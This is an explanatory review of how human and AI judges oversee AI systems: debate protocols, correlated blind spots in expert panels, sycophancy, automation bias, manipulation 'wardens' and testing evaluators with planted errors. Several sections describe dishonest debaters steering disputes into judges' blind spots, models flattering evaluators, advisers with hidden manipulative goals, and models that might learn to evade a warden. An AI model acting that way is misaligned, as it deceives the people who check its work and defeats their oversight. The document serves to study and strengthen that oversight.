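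### What subject knowledge might add

Michael and colleagues recommend judges who are skilled but not experts in the subject, partly for a practical reason. A judge who already knows the answer will choose it whatever the debaters say, so researchers can't learn from the verdict whether debate would work on questions that no human can answer. This is a good reason to use non-experts in experiments, but a weaker one when a developer needs the most accurate verdict available.

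Experts may gain less from a debate than non-experts. According to Carro and colleagues (2026), Kenton and colleagues found that debate does not consistently beat answering the question directly when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An expert who knows as much as the debaters might do just as well by reading the two answers without the debate.

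As models improve, fewer experts will be able to check answers alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes tests of several oversight methods. Debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. A more knowledgeable judge narrows this gap, so expertise could become more valuable in debates even after experts can no longer check answers alone.

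Domain knowledge would probably help judges most when both sides cite real evidence. In a debate about a fictional story, a genuine quotation can settle the dispute. But suppose two AI systems disagree about a drug for a patient with kidney disease, and each quotes a real clinical trial. A lay judge can confirm that both quotations are accurate, but a kidney specialist may also know that one trial excluded patients like this one, and could reject the argument based on that trial even if the opposing system failed to mention the exclusion.

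Some dishonest arguments may also defeat expert judges. In debates about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could give a long argument with at least one wrong step. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could say with confidence where the mistake was. Michael's team did not find this to be a significant problem in debates about stories, where a short quotation often sufficed. In a technical field, an expert judge might also suspect a mistake, but would still have to decide without knowing which step was wrong.

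## Panels of experts and the errors they share

When one expert judge can't tell which step of a long argument is wrong, a developer can ask several experts and take a majority vote. The benefit depends more on whether the experts get the same questions wrong than on how often each expert is right.

### Random and systematic errors

A random error is a mistake the same judge might not repeat. For example, a tired pharmacist might misread a dose but read it correctly the next morning. A systematic error recurs whenever the question comes up, because it results from something the judge believes or habitually overlooks. A pharmacist who learned an outdated dose limit will approve the same wrong answer every time, and so will colleagues who learned it from the same textbook.

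Asking more people reduces random error, but not a systematic error that they all share. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Suppose two pharmacists are each right on 80% of questions, but one makes scattered mistakes and the other is wrong about every question on drug interactions. In a large set of ratings, the first pharmacist's mistakes partly cancel out, while the second's would consistently teach a model to be wrong about interactions.

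### What a majority vote can correct

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews this result and later versions with more realistic assumptions. If three independent experts are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

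p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%.

Now suppose the three experts share a blind spot, so that they all get the same 15% of questions wrong. To average 80% overall, each must be right on 94.1% of the other questions. Their majority is then right on 99.0% of those and on none in the blind spot, or 84.2% overall.

| Experts on the panel | Independent errors | Shared blind spot of 15% |
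|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | just under 85% |

A panel of such experts cannot be right more than 85% of the time, however large it is. By contrast, a majority vote of nine people who are each right only 70% of the time would be right 90.1% of the time if their errors were independent.

However, judgments are rarely independent, even among people with nothing in common. Spiekermann points out in *Jury theorems* that one of two answers is usually easier to recognise as correct. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, jurors will tend to be right together about guilty defendants and wrong together about innocent ones. Evaluators who notice false statements more easily than omissions would tend to miss the same omissions.

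A majority vote can also lower accuracy when most judges are likely to be wrong. If each judge has only a 40% chance of answering a misleading question correctly, a majority vote of three judges is right 35% of the time, and a vote of nine is right 27% of the time. Adding judges improves accuracy only on questions that most of them would get right.

The overlap between judges' errors can be expressed as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how the variance of a panel's error depends on ρ. It implies that K judges are worth about

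K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the experts with the shared blind spot, ρ is about 0.71. Three of them are worth about 1.2 independent experts, and a hundred are worth about 1.4.

### Steering disputes into the blind spot

These figures assume that questions arrive at random, but debaters can influence which questions come up. In a recursive debate, they split a disputed claim into smaller claims until they reach one that a judge can decide. A dishonest debater could choose splits that lead to a claim the judges will get wrong. The table shows how this would affect the experts in the example.

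| Disputes that end in the blind spot | One expert right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 30% | 66% | 69% |
| 50% | 47% | 50% |
| 80% | 19% | 20% |

Once half of the disputes end in the blind spot, the panel does no better than a coin toss, even though its members know as much as before. This is the selection problem again, except that the debater now chooses the question as well as the argument.

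In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, describes this weakness and proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy. A jury helps when its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but if they share a bias, combining their verdicts can amplify the error.

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, June 2026) develops the argument. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. The paper also treats worst-case robustness across all the claims debaters could reach as crucial. By that standard, the panel in the example fails even at 84%, because some reachable questions always produce the wrong verdict.

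A panel offers little protection if the same trick works on all its members. The rhetorical techniques that swayed individual judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues might sway a whole panel. Panel members also rely on the same transcript, so they may all miss a fact that neither debater mentions.

Checking whether evidence is independent may also be difficult. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines a form of debate that relies on a majority vote over separate pieces of evidence for a claim. It argues that a debater could supply evidence that passes any check a judge could run, but whose pieces tend to fail together. The author does not work on debate protocols and posted the argument so that specialists could check it.

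Bias and lack of expertise are partly separate problems. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement and verification limited by expertise. Hiring experts addresses the lack of expertise directly, but it may leave a bias in place or replace it with one common in their profession.

### Debate with a judge who is sometimes wrong

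Another approach is to design the debate so that the honest side can win even if the judge has blind spots. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", proposed a way to do this in a 2025 post for UK AISI. The institute's safety case for debate, by Buhl and colleagues, had already identified systematic human error as a weak point.

Irving models the judge as giving answers that can vary each time a question is asked. A procedure can overcome random errors by repeating the question enough times. To overcome systematic errors, it must find different questions that lead to the same conclusion without relying on the judge's mistakes. Irving thinks this is difficult without further information, so the proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones.

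In the proposed debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions as ones the judge can't be trusted to answer. Whenever the debate reaches one of these, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if some argument for the statement holds no matter which such set of questions the judge gets wrong.

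Suppose Alice claims that a treatment plan is safe, and her whole case depends on a doctor's judgement that the patient resembles those in one trial. Bob can mark that kind of judgement as untrustworthy and win. If Alice also has laboratory results and records of similar patients, Bob may be unable to reject all three without exceeding the limit. This caution also means Alice will lose some true claims that have only one line of support.

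The limit also depends on which set of questions it covers. Experts might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they meet in ordinary practice, while 40% of the disputes between trained debaters might fall within that 1%. A low error rate in ordinary practice therefore doesn't make the debate safe. Irving notes that developers can always observe which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know which questions come up in ordinary practice. For either set, the claim that the judge is rarely wrong remains an assumption.

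A rule covering every possible question is also too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff returns to this saved state before deciding whether to reject each question, so earlier questions can't affect later decisions. Testing Cliff on a sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out a good strategy in advance, which could be very hard. It's also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited ability.

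One commenter on the post asked how anyone could set ε for questions with no known answers. Someone replied that judges' answers could be compared with better ones from larger teams with more expertise and time. This would reveal errors that extra effort corrects, but a larger team that shares the judge's blind spot would confirm the wrong answer. They also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it slightly, but acknowledged that this sets ε by competitiveness rather than safety.

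The other objection used an analogy from computer science. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program will ever stop running, and the judge can answer such questions perfectly. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of those about all programs. Bob could reject the judge's answer to every one of them, and Alice would lose unless she could prove the answer without the judge. The objection seems to apply to the version with Cliff, because the copy is made after Bob has seen the question. In medicine, Bob might be able to reject every judgement about a rare disease, since questions about it make up far less than 1% of medical questions.

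### Debates judged by several people

Carro's team tested both juries and single judges in five experiments with 507 people. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and 3D printing of organs, and the judges were not experts in any of them. Some judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Others took part in a consultancy with a single copy.

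The researchers also asked each judge about a more general belief and recruited roughly equal numbers who were right and wrong about it. Someone who believes that nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft, for example, will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One false belief can therefore produce errors on many related questions, which might create a blind spot. In these experiments, people's general and specific beliefs matched about 67% of the time.

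| What the judges did | Right at the start | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

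The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was the only statistically significant change in the table. In that experiment, 21% of judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. With consultancy, judges switched about equally often in both directions, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect of debate. The two groups that later held discussions also read a debate first, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points.

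To study voting, the researchers combined the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence after the debate gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant.

Most of this improvement came from the debate, since each comparison uses voting both before and after it. Individuals in the experiments that supplied the votes were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so weighted voting added roughly 7 points. Even that advantage is uncertain, because with only 72 groups the voting result has a margin of error of about 11 points.

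The results differed much more according to what the groups believed at the start.

| General belief held by most of the group | Weighted vote right before debate | Weighted vote right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| False | 19.4% | 44.4% |

Debate more than doubled the accuracy of groups that started with a false belief, but those groups were still wrong more often than right. Voting could not remove an error that most members shared. Each row has only 36 groups, and neither increase was significant by itself, but the gap between the rows is very large.

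Discussion didn't help people judge more accurately. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Afterwards, 4.7% of people had switched to the right answer and 5.5% to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident people are more often right. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, but discussion is a problem for this method because it raised confidence without improving accuracy.

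### When the minority is right

A judge who sees an error that the others miss is useful only if the panel doesn't talk that judge out of it. Carro's team studied this with panels of AI judges. They told some judges to start from a true general belief and others from a false one, then had them discuss a debate. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer. The uniform panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the mixed panels used five models, with a different demographic persona for each judge.

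| Panel | Minority judges with a true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with a false belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, minorities that were right yielded to the majority more often than minorities that were wrong. In the three-judge panels, they did so despite being slightly more confident. That difference was not statistically significant, but uniform and mixed panels of seven judges clearly differed. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% and slightly lowered that of the uniform panels.

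Requiring agreement was harmful. In uniform three-judge panels, 54% of minority judges changed their answer when agreement was required, compared with 25% when it was not. The accuracy of the panels required to agree fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion, partly because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong.

Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any method. Mixing different judges helped more, but the mixed panels varied both the model and the persona, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The judges were also AI models, and people may behave differently. A junior doctor might give way to two senior colleagues more readily than an AI judge gives way to a majority, or might persuade them with good reasons.

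### Whether training makes experts err alike

Shared training could create a blind spot, for example if a generation of doctors learned a guideline that later proved wrong. Expertise can also make errors more alike without creating new ones, by reducing random errors. Suppose novices and experts are all wrong about the same 10% of questions. On the rest, novices make random errors 30% of the time and experts 3%. The shared blind spot accounts for 27% of a novice's errors and 79% of an expert's.

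Each expert is right 87% of the time, compared with 63% for a novice. But experts gain less from a panel because training has already removed most of the errors that voting would correct. Neither kind of panel can exceed 90% accuracy, however many members it has.

AI judges can make strongly correlated errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of one model on a standard test, and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of another. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors, possibly in part because all the judges received the same instructions. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

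People who attended the same medical school are less alike than copies of a model, so these correlations can't be applied to doctors. HealthBench's physicians disagreed with each other, which suggests that they don't all make the same mistakes, but their disagreements provide no information about the cases where all of them were wrong.

The kind of diversity that helps probably depends on the task. Political outlook made no clear difference among the judges who ruled on the wildlife preserve and the confidential leak, so adding judges with different politics might do little to make a panel's errors on such cases less alike. Adding people with different legal training could do more, because a shared mistake would be more likely to come from training the judges have in common.

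### What mixing would gain and lose

A developer could also add people from outside the profession. The table uses the earlier example of experts who are right 80% of the time and share a blind spot covering 15% of questions. It adds hypothetical outsiders who are right 70% of the time on every question and whose errors are independent.

| Panel of three | Right on ordinary questions | Right when half of disputes end in the experts' blind spot |
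|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 84.2% | 49.5% |
| Two experts, one outsider | 81.9% | 48.2% |
| One expert, two outsiders | 82.6% | 68.8% |
| Three outsiders | 78.4% | 78.4% |

A single outsider lowers the panel's accuracy in both situations, because the two experts outvote the outsider in the blind spot and the outsider is less reliable elsewhere. Two outsiders can outvote the one expert. They lower accuracy by less than 2 points on ordinary questions and raise it by 19 points when a debater exploits the blind spot.

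The example makes favorable assumptions about outsiders, who have blind spots of their own. They may be more easily impressed by a confident tone, and debaters could learn to exploit that instead. Outsiders may also be right much less than 70% of the time on a technical question, and adding them would then do more harm.

Experts with different blind spots would be better than either kind of panel. If three experts are each right 80% of the time but their 15% blind spots don't overlap, their majority is right 94.3% of the time. Even if a debater steered every dispute into one of those blind spots, the other two would outvote the mistaken expert 88.6% of the time. For a disputed heart treatment, a developer might combine a cardiologist, a pharmacologist and a clinical trials statistician. Each would need to know enough about the question to be right without the others, which becomes harder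 to arrange as questions become more specialised.

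## Choosing, briefing and testing human evaluators

A developer who assembles a panel like this must also decide what its members see before they judge, and test whether they catch errors. The right precautions depend on which of the three views of expert evaluators is correct. If skilled people defend what they already believe, the developer should hide their opinions from the model and have them commit to a judgement before they read its answer. If knowledge protects people, the developer should above all give each question to someone who knows the subject. If expertise doesn't protect against persuasion, the developer should change what evaluators see and test them with answers written to mislead.

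### Matching expertise to the question

Specialists are scarce and expensive, so a developer needs to know where they make a difference. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a dataset in which both crowd workers and screened domain experts compared AI answers. The models ranked in the same order whether the experts or the crowd judged them, but two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Crowd workers may therefore be good enough to decide which model is better overall. The choice of rater matters more when training a reward model, because it learns from each verdict separately, and a single expert's verdict is an unreliable label.

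Subject knowledge gave tutors some protection in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions. When the AI suggested a wrong label without explaining it, tutors were wrong in 66% of cases and online workers in 76%. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. This fits the pessimistic view, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the tutors had lost their advantage.

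Another option is to let an AI system handle the easy cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several online raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters were right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

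This method leaves many errors unexamined. The AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people checked. The AI was confident in the other 125 or so, so no rater would see them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between language models to decide where experts should spend their effort, which would miss any mistake that all the models make. A developer who uses either method should also send evaluators a random sample of the cases that look safe.

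### Recording a judgement first

Physicians in the dermatology study seemed to defer to the AI more when they saw its diagnosis first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that varied this order when people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected people's judgements most when they received it before giving their own.

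Recording an evaluator's first judgement also shows what the AI changed. Without that record, a developer can't tell whether an evaluator who approves a wrong answer was persuaded by the AI or already believed the answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams agreed on an answer before they saw suggestions from two AI systems, so the researchers could compare each team's answers before and after. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even with a recorded first judgement, nobody can infer how much a person relied on advice that matched it.

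The method takes time, since a doctor who writes a treatment plan before rating one does much of the work twice. Asking only for the main points, such as the drug and dose the doctor expects to see, would be quicker. If skilled reasoners defend their positions, a doctor who has written down the wrong drug may reject a plan that names the right one. A developer should check that the method doesn't make evaluators reject more right answers.

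### Hiding evaluators' opinions from the model

A sycophantic model can tailor its answer to an evaluator's opinion only if it knows or can guess that opinion. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 40 debatable questions as statements with the same content. Three models' responses to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than their responses to the questions, and the scores rose with the user's certainty. An evaluator who wants to know whether a contract clause is enforceable should therefore ask without saying what they think. The questions had no clear answers, so the experiment measured agreement and flattery, not how often the models were wrong.

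Having a model rephrase a statement as a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Such instructions can backfire. In *SWAY* (2026), one made a Llama model more sycophantic and two Claude models more likely to disagree with the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that deferred less to users were also less likely to accept well-supported information, so a developer who measures only sycophancy may end up with a model that resists correction. Hiding the user's opinion from the model avoids this problem because it doesn't change how the model treats new evidence.

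Developers should also withhold stored profiles of their evaluators from the models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models behaved very differently when they had a memory profile of the user. But none of this stops training from teaching a model an opinion that most raters share.

### Checklists and evidence

Legal training seems to keep judges' politics out of their rulings, but it doesn't remove every bias. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) concludes from a wide range of studies that judges rely heavily on intuition. In one experiment, judges who learned how an appeal had ended tended to say they would have predicted that outcome. In another, judges decided whether a police officer had enough grounds to search a car. About 24% said yes before any search, and 28% said yes when they knew the search had turned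 up drugs and a murder weapon, a difference that was not significant. One explanation is that judges have detailed legal rules to work through when they rule on searches, but not when they predict appeals.

That supports giving evaluators a checklist, but only indirectly, because the two tasks differed in other ways and neither experiment compared judges with and without one. A checklist for a treatment plan might have evaluators check which patients the cited trial excluded and which drug interactions the answer leaves out. Questions about omissions are especially useful because professionals find them hard to notice. Specialists should probably write the checklist, since the one GPT-4 wrote for Recchia's participants didn't help them.

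The form of any AI help also matters, and evaluators whose job is to catch errors are better helped by evidence alone than by evidence with the AI's verdict. Jain's team gave raters different versions of the fact-checker's output on the 280 difficult sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, search results and quoted evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised it to about 85%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence alone and 61.5% without help, which was not a significant difference, but adding the reasoning and verdict made raters significantly worse.

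These benefits disappeared as the raters gained practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the quoted evidence no longer helped, and the version with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the difficult sentences. The raters were online workers, so the result doesn't show how specialists would respond, but a developer shouldn't assume that help tested on novices will also work for specialists.

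### Paying for accuracy and allowing "I don't know"

An evaluator who says "I don't know" at least doesn't approve an error, and the developer can send the case to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that AI advice almost eliminates this response. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong.

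In the first two experiments, with 314 and 310 people, participants who could ask the AI about each question declined to answer 6% and 3% of the questions, compared with 36% and 44% among people without AI. In the other three experiments, half of the participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as a rater sees an output without asking for it.

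| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know": without AI / with AI | Right answers: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request (812 people) | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| AI on request (812 people) | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| AI on request, with payment reminders (843) | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| AI on request, with payment reminders (843) | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
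| AI shown automatically (853) | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| AI shown automatically (853) | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. In the experiment with 812 people, those not paid for accuracy reported an average confidence of 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

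Payment helped somewhat. Paid participants asked for advice less often, and those with access to AI gave more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on saying "I don't know", but found no significant evidence of this. Even with payment, participants who saw the AI's answer automatically were wrong on about 79% of questions. Under the payment rule, they would have lost an average of 39 cents over the six questions, while declining every question would have cost them nothing.

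A developer can encourage evaluators to decline more often by raising the penalty. If a right verdict earns a and a wrong one costs b, answering pays off only when the evaluator's chance of being right is above

b / (a + b)

If a wrong verdict costs as much as a right one earns, evaluators break even when they are right 50% of the time. If it costs four times as much, they break even at 80%. But a rule to answer only above the break-even point depends on evaluators knowing how likely they are to be right. In the 812-person experiment, paid participants with AI were 74% confident on average and right 17% of the time, so many would probably have answered despite a heavier penalty.

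The AI in these experiments was almost always wrong, so they can't show how people respond to one that is usually right. In that case, declining less often may be sensible. The experiments also tested members of the public on film trivia, and specialists may be better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. The case for payment relies mainly on the view that people defend their beliefs.

### Withholding unreliable advice

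If evaluators can't resist wrong advice, a developer can try to keep it from them. One way is selective prediction, in which an AI system withholds the predictions most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 American clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none.

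Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI always gave its prediction for all three conditions. For the other 134, it withheld predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

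| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed conditions as often as when they saw wrong advice. They had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction wasn't evidence for or against a condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or paid more attention to the conditions the AI gave predictions for. Raters might make a similar mistake if an AI assistant checks some claims in an answer and declines to comment on others.

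Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time. Withholding those predictions restored 2 points for the physicians and 13 for the others. These differences fit the view that knowledge protects people, but the researchers did not test them for significance because the groups were too small. Participants also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop in accuracy on later cases.

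A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would withhold them less accurately. Persuasive errors are a particular problem because the model's confidence in them may be as high as in its right answers.

### Warning evaluators about manipulation

The easiest precaution is a short briefing. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a language model that tried to change their political views. Some first read that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the model would argue had no significant additional effect.

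General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning didn't make people suspicious of AI altogether. But the experiments covered only political attitudes, so they don't show whether warned people would also resist accurate arguments about facts.

A second AI system can give more specific warnings. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden" model that reads a user's conversation with another model and privately warns the user when it detects signs of manipulation. The warden can't block or change what the other model writes. Each of 120 people made four decisions with AI advisers, such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. Two of the advisers were honest and two had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate.

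The manipulative advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios. In the hiring scenario, it was 19 points and not statistically significant. Some people would have made the worse choice anyway, so these rates don't measure how often the manipulation worked.

The wardens also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to follow honest advisers. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, a warden does more good than harm only when at least 20% of conversations are manipulative, because it prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 per 100 honest ones. If approving a manipulative answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting an honest one, that threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden may therefore suit a final safety check better than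 everyday rating. The 8.6-point estimate comes from only about 120 honest conversations with a warden and 120 without, so the true drop could be much larger or close to zero.

A warden doesn't need to be as capable as the model it monitors. In the experiment with people, the warden was an older, weaker model than the advisers. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations with language models in place of users. Manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, but the manipulators had not been trained against a warden. A model trained to get past a warden might learn which kinds of manipulation the warden misses.

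The researchers also gave some manipulators information about the user's personality and knowledge, but this did not significantly improve their success. Estimates for the four scenarios ranged from 19 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment with people could easily have missed a benefit. The simulations showed no clear benefit either. Hiding an evaluator's general profile may therefore matter less than hiding their opinion on the question itself.

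### Testing evaluators with planted errors

A developer can test whether any of these precautions works on its own evaluators by planting answers it already knows to be right or wrong among the ordinary ones. It can also pay evaluators for accuracy on the planted answers, as long as they can't tell which answers were planted. Planted errors may also help evaluators stay alert. UK AISI warns that people who audit AI systems may see almost nothing but acceptable work, which makes it hard to keep looking for rare failures.

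The planted errors should include persuasive ones. A developer could prepare a right and a wrong answer to each question, write each in a plain and a persuasive form, and show each evaluator only one of the four versions. If only the wrong answers were persuasive, evaluators could score well by rejecting anything persuasive. To imitate a model that has learned what evaluators accept, the developer could generate many wrong arguments, try them on a separate group and keep those that persuade most often. Some errors should agree with the evaluator's recorded opinions and others should contradict them, to test whether experts are more likely to accept errors that support their own views.

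The results should include at least the wrong-acceptance rate and the wrong-rejection rate, which is the share of right answers that the evaluator rejects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly scores people separately on following wrong AI advice and overriding right advice. A warning that lowered wrong acceptance from 40% to 25% but raised wrong rejection from 10% to 25% would have made evaluators stricter, but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

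A short test gives only a rough estimate of how often an individual evaluator approves errors. An evaluator who approves 4 of 20 planted errors has an estimated wrong-acceptance rate of 20%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. One who catches all 20 could still have a true rate of almost 14%. The test will also underestimate the rate if planted errors are so common that evaluators become unusually suspicious.

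Developers need to replace the planted answers regularly, because evaluators may come to recognise old ones and a new model may make different kinds of errors. They also need to retest the precautions, since Jain's raters stopped benefiting from AI help once they had more practice. Even new planted answers contain only errors that somebody has already identified, so they can't reveal a blind spot that the developers share with the evaluators.

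### How many judgements a test needs

Comparing experts with novices takes more data than many studies collect. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If accuracy is near 50%, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is about

7.84 × 0.25 × k / d²

where d is the difference to detect and k is the number of groups in the comparison. The 7.84 comes from the significance level and the 80% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a judgement that is right half the time.

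| Question | Groups | Judgements per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are experts 10 points more accurate than novices? | 2 | about 390 | about 780 |
| Does persuasion hurt novices 10 points more than it hurts experts? | 4 | about 780 | about 3,120 |

The second question needs four groups because the study must measure experts and novices both with and without persuasion. Each of the four estimates adds random error, so each group must be twice as large as in a two-group comparison, which makes the total four times as large. To detect a difference of 5 points instead of 10, the study would need about 12,500 judgements.

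If persuasion hurt novices 10 points more than experts, a study with 50 judgements in each of the four groups would detect the difference only about 11% of the time. Small studies that find "no effect of expertise" are therefore weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. For example, the test of rhetoric in AI debates had 369 judges who gave one verdict each. Marcoccia's team planned its samples to detect the combined effect of AI advice and payment, but even with more than 800 people per experiment, the margins of error on that effect were 7 to 8 points.

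These totals assume independent verdicts, but verdicts from the same person are usually correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, 20 verdicts from one evaluator provide only about as much information as seven independent ones. A study that put different people in each of the four groups would need about 113 evaluators per group, or 226 experts and 226 novices. If every evaluator instead judged ten plain and ten persuasive answers, stable differences between people would largely cancel out, and about 78 experts and 78 novices might be enough. The evaluators would need to judge many different errors, because even thousands of verdicts on the same five wrong answers would show only how people respond to those five.
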